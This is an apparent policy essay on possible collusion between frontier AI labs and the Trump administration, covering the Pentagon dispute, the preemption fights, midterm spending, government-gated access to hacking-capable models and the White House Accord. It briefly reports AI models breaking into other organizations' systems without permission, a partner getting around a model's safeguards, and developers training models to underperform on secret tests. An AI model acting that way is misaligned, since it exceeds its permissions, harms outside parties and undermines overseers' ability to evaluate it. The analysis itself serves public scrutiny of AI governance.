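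Anthropic still had customers outside the federal government. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on the weekend after Trump's post. The federal ban did not bind state governments, and California was among the customers still willing to work with the company. The Pentagon's 2025 award had been small compared with Anthropic's revenue, so the company could afford to lose it as long as Hegseth could not scare everyone else away. Lin's order prevented him from doing so.

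### What the quarrels imply about collusion

Anthropic's conduct is strong evidence that it wasn't colluding with the administration. It publicly refused a demand from the president's appointee over surveillance of Americans and the use of force without human soldiers, the areas where collusion would be most dangerous. It had little reason to stage the dispute, which threatened billions of dollars in revenue shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could still collude later, under other leaders or greater pressure. In September 2026, four days after losing in the appeals court, it signed Trump's voluntary accord on AI along with its competitors.

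The administration's conduct was coercion, even though it failed to change Anthropic's position. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. That example would warn the other labs, which had all seen Trump use the same method on law firms the year before. Coercion is not collusion, but it can produce some of the same results, such as a chief executive removing a safeguard out of fear.

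The most important open questions concern the companies that reached agreements with the military. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI, Google or xAI agreed to help anyone break the law, and their agreements may be only sales contracts with a demanding customer. They may also have kept more influence over how the military uses AI by staying than by leaving, as OpenAI argued. But most of the work is classified, and the full contracts are not public. If an official asked one of these labs to help with something illegal, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the lab refused publicly, as Anthropic did, or if someone inside the lab disclosed it.

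## How Congress, the states and voters limited the alliance

Outsiders can see little of what the labs agreed with the military, but the White House and several AI companies spent a year and a half publicly trying to stop states from regulating AI. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout, but by December 2026 Congress had still not enacted a law overriding state AI rules, and voters had just given both chambers to the Democrats.

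### How the moratorium lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who was then close to Trump, said afterward that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban to fit the chamber's budget rules, so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to get a share of new broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a former press secretary to Trump. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and musicians. About a day later she abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in trying to remove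 the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

The vote count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they knew they would lose. But the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed only four Republicans to win, and Republicans opposed the measure for quite different reasons. The governors wanted to keep their own powers, Blackburn was protecting Nashville's musicians, and Hawley distrusted the companies.

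Republican leaders tried again that November. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new preemption language. They considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and Trump publicly backed the idea. They left it out after objections from Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, and others.

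### What the executive order could do

On December 11 Trump signed his order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for reporting that he had. The order instead set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, had the Commerce Department list the burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

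The threat did not stop the states. By June 2026 their legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. The Illinois legislature voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors, which went further than California's law. The bill's sponsor told the Associated Press that people in Illinois are "pretty independent." ABC News notes that state lawmakers had dropped some broader bills, but mainly because governors thought they were too hard on the industry.

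The administration came closest to victory in Colorado. A 2024 law there required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. Its lawyers argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

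Colorado's Democratic attorney general then joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines. A magistrate judge paused enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the new law drops many of the provisions xAI had attacked.

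In this lawsuit, government lawyers helped a frontier lab whose owner had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on elections, mostly for the president's party. That looks like a favor, but the lawyers acted openly, in a court that could have ruled against them. Colorado had also already delayed the law because businesses complained, so the lawsuit probably hastened a retreat already under way.

Members of Congress tried again in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years. Their draft would also have written some existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state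 laws*, 2026), and leading members of both parties attacked it. The proposed ban had shrunk from ten years to five and then to three, but it still did not pass.

On preemption, the White House, the House leadership and some of the world's richest companies wanted roughly the same thing, and Democrats, governors and populist Republicans stopped them. If the companies had captured the federal government, they should have won. The defeat is weaker evidence against secret cooperation, because preemption needs a public vote and a president who wanted a lab's help with something illegal would not seek one.

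### Where the election money went

Some of the same companies and investors also tried to influence who would be elected to the next Congress. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described AI super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. The money came from OpenAI's investors and its president, Greg Brockman, not the company itself. The largest of these networks, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Public First, a rival network backed substantially by Anthropic, wanted stricter rules.

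Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, taking Senate seats from Republicans in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

| Who spent | What they wanted | Amount | Result |
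|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and similar groups | Light regulation and one federal law overriding the states | $27.9M | The network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
| Public First and other critics of light regulation | Binding safety rules or less power for the industry | $44.4M | Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network | Friendly rules for cryptocurrency | $154.5M | It lost three of its four competitive general-election races |
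| Elon Musk | Republican control of Washington and Texas | Nearly $500M | Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, and a Senate seat and the governorship in Texas |

The first two rows come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the third from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), and Musk's total from *Big Tech's Left Turn* (Passantino, 2026). Another tracker's total for AI super PAC spending is $79 million instead of $72.3 million. The widely quoted $250 million also includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which makes up about two-thirds of it.

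Headlines about AI money losing the election are slightly misleading, because groups that wanted tougher rules outspent groups friendly to the industry by more than half. The two sides also fought each other. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future attacked him and Public First supported him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an ally.

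After that it became more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending in such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

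Money can make a difference in a close race, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most candidates probably won or lost because of their party. Public First's results suggest this, because it supported Democrats and Republicans with similar views on AI, and the winners were mostly Democrats. Gage warns that party may also explain the results of two groups that campaigned against the industry's allies. All 11 candidates they targeted lost, but most were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party.

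Musk's spending matters more to the question of collusion. Musk, who owns xAI and SpaceX, spent about six times as much as all the AI super PACs combined to keep the president's party in control of Congress. On Election Day he posted a message telling his followers to vote Republican, then deleted it within hours. Someone who depends on a friendly government has a strong reason to prevent a change of power, and Musk evidently tried to do so, but he did it by campaigning, and voters could still overrule him.

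### What voters objected to

Voters were clearest about data centers, opposing them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Almost half of these were in Ohio, where OpenAI plans to lease most of a huge campus. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put limits on large operators that seek tax breaks. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these places are not a fair sample of the country, but the number of wins for opponents is still striking.

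These votes also limit what the federal government can do for the labs. In his order on state AI laws, Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would leave most state rules on data-center infrastructure in place. A company that gets a federal permit quickly may still be unable to build because the town has banned its data center.

Democrats noticed the anger, and their candidates ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). The party had for decades presented itself as a friend of Silicon Valley. The journalist Michael Scherer, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026), dates the party's turn against the industry to Trump's second inauguration, where technology billionaires served as "background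 props." If he is right, the companies lost Democrats' goodwill by becoming close to Trump.

It is harder to say how much AI itself mattered. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that AI was rarely the campaign's main issue. Both can be true, because people asked directly about a subject tend to say it matters, and someone angry about an electricity bill may count that as a view on data centers.

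Voters distrusted technology executives before those executives allied with Trump. In 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Winsor (2026) reports in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that by September 2026 large majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted tougher rules for AI. He thought Democratic leaders seemed oddly reluctant to take up the cause.

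### How executives approached the new majority

If companies accommodate whoever governs, they should start courting the likely winners before the votes are counted, and several did. In early October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) found industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress just after the White House had welcomed them warmly. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Meta parted with Joel Kaplan, the Republican who had managed Mark Zuckerberg's relations with Trump.

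After the election, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called himself "progressive" eight times in one interview, by Passantino's count. In the spring he had cheerfully predicted that AI would reduce the power of educated women who vote Democratic. On election night, Altman posted that people should not hand control of the future to superintelligence, a statement vague enough to please almost anyone.

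OpenAI's leaders took different political approaches. On October 17, less than three weeks before the election, Brockman and his wife sat with Trump at a fundraising dinner for MAGA Inc., according to a Vanity Fair report cited by Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. OpenAI may have wanted one executive to maintain access to the president while another sought allies in Congress, or the two men may simply have different politics.

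The old pattern may well return. In 2020 Juleanna Glover, who advises chief executives on Washington, sent Musk's phone number to everyone she knew in Biden's campaign because she could see him turning against the Democrats. Biden's staff ignored her. *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, recounts that she now advises Democrats to leave the other technology giants alone. Her story suggests that some attention from Biden might have kept Musk from becoming Trump's largest donor. It is hard to know whether a phone call would have been enough, but if so, Musk's loyalty to the Democrats was not very deep.

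### What Democrats plan to investigate

From January 3, 2027, Democrats will chair the committees of both chambers and can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations lawmakers have promised, under headings that include AI companies, data centers, chip exports, Musk's businesses and the White House's ties to the industry. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts expects a large number of subpoenas.

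The first formal step came on November 13, when the Democratic senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told Musk to preserve all records about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in Ukraine. The company had restricted service there that fall. The senators could not yet compel him to comply.

Companies could be a better source of evidence than officials. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department answers to the president and may not prosecute. A federal statute lets the Senate ask a court to enforce subpoenas against private companies, but it mostly excludes executive officials who claim a government privilege. Investigators who want a lab's emails to the White House may therefore find it easier to get them from the lab.

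On November 23 Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump pressed the board, although Congress was still examining the company's compliance with export controls. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked, "Who in our government weighed in?" Three House Republicans, Rick Crawford, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, said questions about national security remained. Three House committees still planned to interview Huang on December 1, and a spokesperson for one of them said the reinstatement changed nothing. Nvidia is not a frontier lab, but these Republicans were questioning a company that a president of their own party had just helped, as we would expect if oversight still works.

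### How much Congress has left undone

Congress has talked about AI far more than it has legislated. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) described more willingness to regulate AI but no quick way to do it. Blocking preemption preserved state laws, but no federal statute limited what a frontier lab could build or what it could secretly do for a president.

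A Democratic Congress will not find this easy to change. As Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. With 258 House seats and about 54 Senate seats, Democrats would be 32 representatives and about 13 senators short. They have more power over spending, because they can refuse to fund a program or attach conditions to a spending bill the president needs, although he could veto that bill too and blame them for the shutdown.

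In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) gives reasons to expect little from Congress. In 2018 it held dramatic hearings after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, but no federal law has yet addressed this. In 2023 senators invited the heads of AI labs to a series of forums, where Haven also spoke. The forums produced a list of suggestions for committees. Haven blames both parties for giving in to the industry's money, and expects the companies to try to win Democrats back with weak rules that sound reasonable.

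Some of that money backed members of the new majority. Leading the Future put most of its general-election spending into safe seats and has a separate arm for Democrats. Spending on safe seats changes few results, but it gives winners a reason to be grateful, or at least not to make enemies. Fairshake uses the same method. White thinks much of its influence comes from lawmakers' fear of being its next target, and that this fear has now faded. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

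Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the new Congress was elected, according to Smith. Investors may have feared that the companies would lose favors from Washington, or simply that they would face higher costs for data centers.

Investigations also come after the event. Congress learned about the NSA's work with the telephone companies years too late to prevent it, and then protected the companies from lawsuits. If a lab had secretly given a president the means to ignore Congress, a subpoena would be of little use.

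The Democrats' hostility may strengthen some of the ties they want to break. An executive who expects subpoenas and hostile laws from one party has more reason to help the other stay in office. Musk may already be in that position. Most other executives seem to think they can still get along with both parties. They will need to, because Trump will control contracts, export licenses and federal land until January 2029. Until then, no one will know how the companies would treat him without that power.

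## How the ties changed in 2026

Trump's influence over the labs grew a great deal during 2026, and losing Congress did not end it. At the end of 2025, his administration could give a lab contracts, permits and publicity, or withhold them. Six months later, it had driven one lab to take its best models off the market and was approving another's customers. Trump also suggested that the public could own part of the AI companies, and in September six of them signed a safety accord with him.

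### How Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to its own model before the government did. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A model that finds such flaws can also help someone break into computers, so Anthropic did not sell it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the eleven outside partners that got it first, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got it. Both groups were supposed to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

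In the spring of 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. Officials cited security and worried that the expansion would leave too little computing power for government users, which Anthropic denied. On June 2 the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions weeks of close work with the US government beforehand, so officials had presumably dropped their objection.

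Trump signed an executive order on the same day. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process for models that are very good at hacking:

1. The director of the NSA decides, with the help of classified tests, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model."
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to anyone else.
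3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners," who get the model early.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorize a mandatory license. It sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have a model before everyone else gets it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that a voluntary process could miss important models if a major developer declined to join.

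### The June shutdown

Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted a lab without its consent. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to the public. On the evening of June 12, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for all customers within hours. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

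The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a license before sensitive technology goes abroad. Under its rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can impose the requirement at once by sending a company a private letter, a method it used earlier to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called this framework plausible, unlike the supply-chain-risk designation.

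It is much less clear that using a model is an export. When someone in Paris types a question to Claude, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer is sent to Paris. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring foreign remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein considered whether dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. According to a reply on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not specify any such answers.

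The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed Amazon's research and agreed with Anthropic. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who gave another reason for the order, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This would better explain why the order singled out foreigners.

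The order was coercion as defined here, even if the danger was real. Regulators often force companies to act, as when they order a recall of cars with bad brakes, but they normally work from a published standard and have to show some evidence. The department published neither a standard nor evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth used the occasion to gloat about having thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. All this suggests that the earlier quarrel at least influenced the decision.

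Then the administration turned to OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with it. On June 26 the company announced that, at the government's request, only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 of these customers, whom OpenAI did not name (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said that this sort of process should not "become the long-term default." Representative Lori Trahan objected that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model."

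Officials made a request of OpenAI, which required no legal power, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. The voluntary process in Trump's order became much harder to decline once labs knew what the Commerce Department might do to one that displeased it.

Commerce eased its controls on Mythos 5 the same day. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* describes a letter that exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls at the end of June after weeks of negotiation.

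| 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations | Anthropic |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 200 organizations | Anthropic, after talks with the government |
| June 12 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic then shut off everyone |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | A list of specific organizations | The Commerce Department |
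| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers | The administration approved them |
| October onward | Mythos 5.1, then 5.2 | Security teams and life scientists who pass vetting | Anthropic runs the vetting, and the government's part in it is unclear |

### A list that outsiders cannot check

In July, CNBC reported that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases. A White House official denied this and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies." ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reprints the story, including both accounts. The denial is hard to reconcile with the events of June, though CNBC's sources were anonymous and may have been describing a plan that officials later softened.

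The administration decided not to publish its AI framework, so outsiders could not settle the question by reading the rules. On August 4 it went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies, all of which agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found that companies that weren't invited did not know what it contained. In September a coalition from the left and right asked for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favors the big companies that have read the rules. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

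The NSA can reasonably keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review, and attackers would learn what the government fears most. These risks don't justify hiding how a company becomes a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called the status one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that nobody outside the administration knew how to get it.

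Suppose two hospital chains use the same faulty software, and the owner of one has criticized the president. If only the other chain gets early access to a model that can find the fault, that chain can repair its systems weeks sooner. The critic's chain would have no published criteria to cite in a complaint, and might never learn why it was left out. In the spring, Platformer reported a similar fear, that officials would use reviews to punish "woke" models or extract favors from labs.

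The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes another weakness: the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that independent research centers that already do classified work for the government assess the models, and that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The tests would remain secret and the government would still make the final decision, but favoritism would be much easier to spot.

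In September the administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Such a delay has a sensible security argument behind it, but foreign testers don't answer to Trump, so they are among the people most likely to report a problem that he and a lab would both prefer to hide.

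### Does this amount to exclusive access?

AI safety writers were already worried about exclusive access in the spring, when Anthropic was still choosing its partners alone. They generally thought it sensible to give defenders access first. But Mythos could let a group disrupt a country's computers during a political crisis with fewer skilled people, and one company was deciding who could prepare. Anyone planning a coup would therefore have an obvious reason to pressure or infiltrate that company.

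Involving the government is an improvement because it gives the choice to people whom voters can eventually remove. But officials and lab executives now decide together, in private, who gets the most capable models first, and the worst case in the collusion argument requires those same two groups to cooperate. A June 5 presidential memorandum, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff, so during the first 30 days the government could have a capability that almost nobody else has.

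The unpublished framework seems to offer some protection against abuse. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), officials from several parts of the administration take part in each review, and labs must log everyone who uses a model during the 30 days. A log makes it harder for a chief executive or an official to use the model secretly. The framework also limits how many of a lab's employees can use the model in that period, which lowers the risk of theft but leaves fewer people who might notice something wrong.

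So far, though, the access has not been very exclusive or lasted very long. Anthropic's first partners included a bank, a nonprofit foundation, and direct competitors such as Google and Microsoft. Fable 5 went back on sale within weeks. In July a Chinese lab released Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, though not necessarily with Mythos at hacking. The scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* assume a much larger gap between what insiders can use and what everyone else can use.

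Anthropic also seems to have recovered some control. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply to the company's own verification programs and does not mention government approval of individual customers. Officials may still have a veto under the unpublished framework, but if so, they have either used it sparingly or not made it public.

### If the public owned part of a lab

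In June 2026 Trump also suggested that the government might take a stake in leading AI companies. O'Brien quotes him as saying that "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies." OpenAI reportedly offered about 5%, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a rival bill. Public ownership therefore has some appeal on both the right and the left.

Supporters of a public stake in AI companies reasonably argue that if AI does more of the work people now do for wages, more of the country's income will go to its owners, and most Americans own little or none of these companies. A public stake would give everyone a share without Congress having to agree on a new tax every few years. Alaska has done something similar with oil since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state fund.

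A 5% stake in OpenAI, however, would not make Americans rich or make the government depend on the company for money, as oil states depend on oil. OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding in September at a value of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The stake would then be worth $70 billion, which is about $200 for each American, or about 1% of what the federal government spends in a year.

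The conflict of interest would still be serious. If a government test found that OpenAI's new model was dangerous, and publishing the result would cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on its own shares by publishing. Officials might well publish the result anyway, but they would have a reason to withhold it that they do not have now. A government that owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would also gain if a slow review of Anthropic's next model sent customers to OpenAI.

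The government already has an interest in every lab's success because it taxes corporate profits, but the 21% rate is the same for all of them, so it gives officials no reason to prefer one. A public stake could work the same way if the government took an equal percentage of every frontier lab and put non-voting shares in an independent fund. It could also give the shares directly to citizens, which would keep them out of a president's hands. But voters who owned shares might resent any politician who regulated the labs, so this would not remove the conflict entirely.

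Politicians have discussed public stakes openly, and nothing about the proposals suggests a plan to escape legal limits. The danger is that the stakes would make companies and the government more dependent on each other, as the Intel deal did, at a time when the government also decides when a lab can release its main product. A lab might offer shares to benefit the public or to get its next model approved, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

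### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Their companies should:

- monitor models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
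- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it as well;
- have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies had good reason to include hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards.

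The accord imposes no penalties or legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Basu saw it as the government choosing self-regulation in response to an alarming series of safety failures. Sacks defended it, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety under Trump's leadership. In July he had warned that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down." Amodei called the accord only "a start," and its text does leave room for later laws.

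Each company is to arrange its own outside audit, as companies do for their financial accounts. An accounting firm that approves false accounts can face lawsuits and lose its right to audit, but the accord sets no similar consequences for AI auditors.

The accord is poor evidence of collusion, since Trump published it the day the companies signed it and it gives neither side any new power. It could be read as regulatory capture because the companies are to work out their own standards, though most of them had made equally voluntary promises to Biden. It also does little to restrain either side, because it gives nobody the job of checking what a lab might do for the president.

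### Why the antitrust suit is a different charge

Eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. This would be antitrust collusion, and the alleged victims are subscribers who might have had better chatbots sooner.

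To win, the subscribers would need to show that the companies made an agreement. Four executives who separately say that AI is moving too fast have not necessarily made one. American courts also generally allow competitors to ask the government together for a new law, even one that would reduce competition. The case would be much stronger if emails showed that the companies had privately agreed to delay particular models.

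The antitrust claim could be true even if no official did anything wrong and no one sought illegal power. If anything, it counts slightly against a secret partnership with the White House, because the executives were calling for a slowdown while the president wanted to press ahead. Labs could be guilty of antitrust collusion without helping a president who wanted to ignore the law, or could help such a president without breaking antitrust law.

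Cooperation between AI labs bears on the risk of collusion with the government because rivalry between labs is among the main protections against it. Companies that meet regularly to agree on standards may become less willing to expose one another. But they may also need to meet to share warnings about dangerous models, and fear of antitrust lawsuits could stop them. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

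### Are their fortunes now bound together?

The day after reporting on the accord, Basu (2026) argued in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that the fortunes of Trump and the industry had become "so tightly bound" that neither could disown a failure. Trump has staked his legacy on winning the AI race, and the companies have staked billions on the policies he favors. Spending on AI infrastructure may reach $10.3 trillion by 2032. Since 2024, the largest builders have spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI than they have earned from it. If the boom collapses or a model causes a disaster, voters will probably blame both Trump and the companies.

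This is true, but sharing a risk is different from depending on each other. Two parties can be hurt by the same event even if either could leave without hurting the other. For example, most presidents depend on a strong economy, and most big industries do badly when it weakens.

The Trump administration has acted as if it doesn't need Anthropic. It made the company's newest models unavailable in June, and the Pentagon still won't use Claude. Two weeks after Amodei met with Trump to sign the accord, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to overturn the Pentagon's decision. OpenAI criticized the access process while complying with it. Partners hiding an illegal scheme would have good reason to avoid public fights like these, which draw scrutiny from reporters, judges and congressional committees.

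The relationship is harder to leave than it was in 2025. A lab would then have lost a small part of its revenue if the Pentagon had canceled its award, but the Commerce Department has now shown that it can stop the sale of a lab's most valuable product in an evening. The government also has more to lose, because agencies want the newest models and, as Rozenshtein noted in June, a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. That may be why both sides settled so quickly.

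Some of these changes could still be undone. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) classes the influence of AI companies as reversible but a society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. A new president could publish or scrap the access rules, but agencies and hospitals that had reorganized their work around these models would find it much harder to stop using them.

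Shared blame also gives officials a reason to keep quiet about a bad test result, and the framework's secrecy would make that easy. In June they did publicize their complaint about Fable within a day, but Fable belonged to the lab they liked least. Nobody outside the government knows whether they would do the same if a dangerous model came from a company whose president had given $25 million to Trump's political committee.
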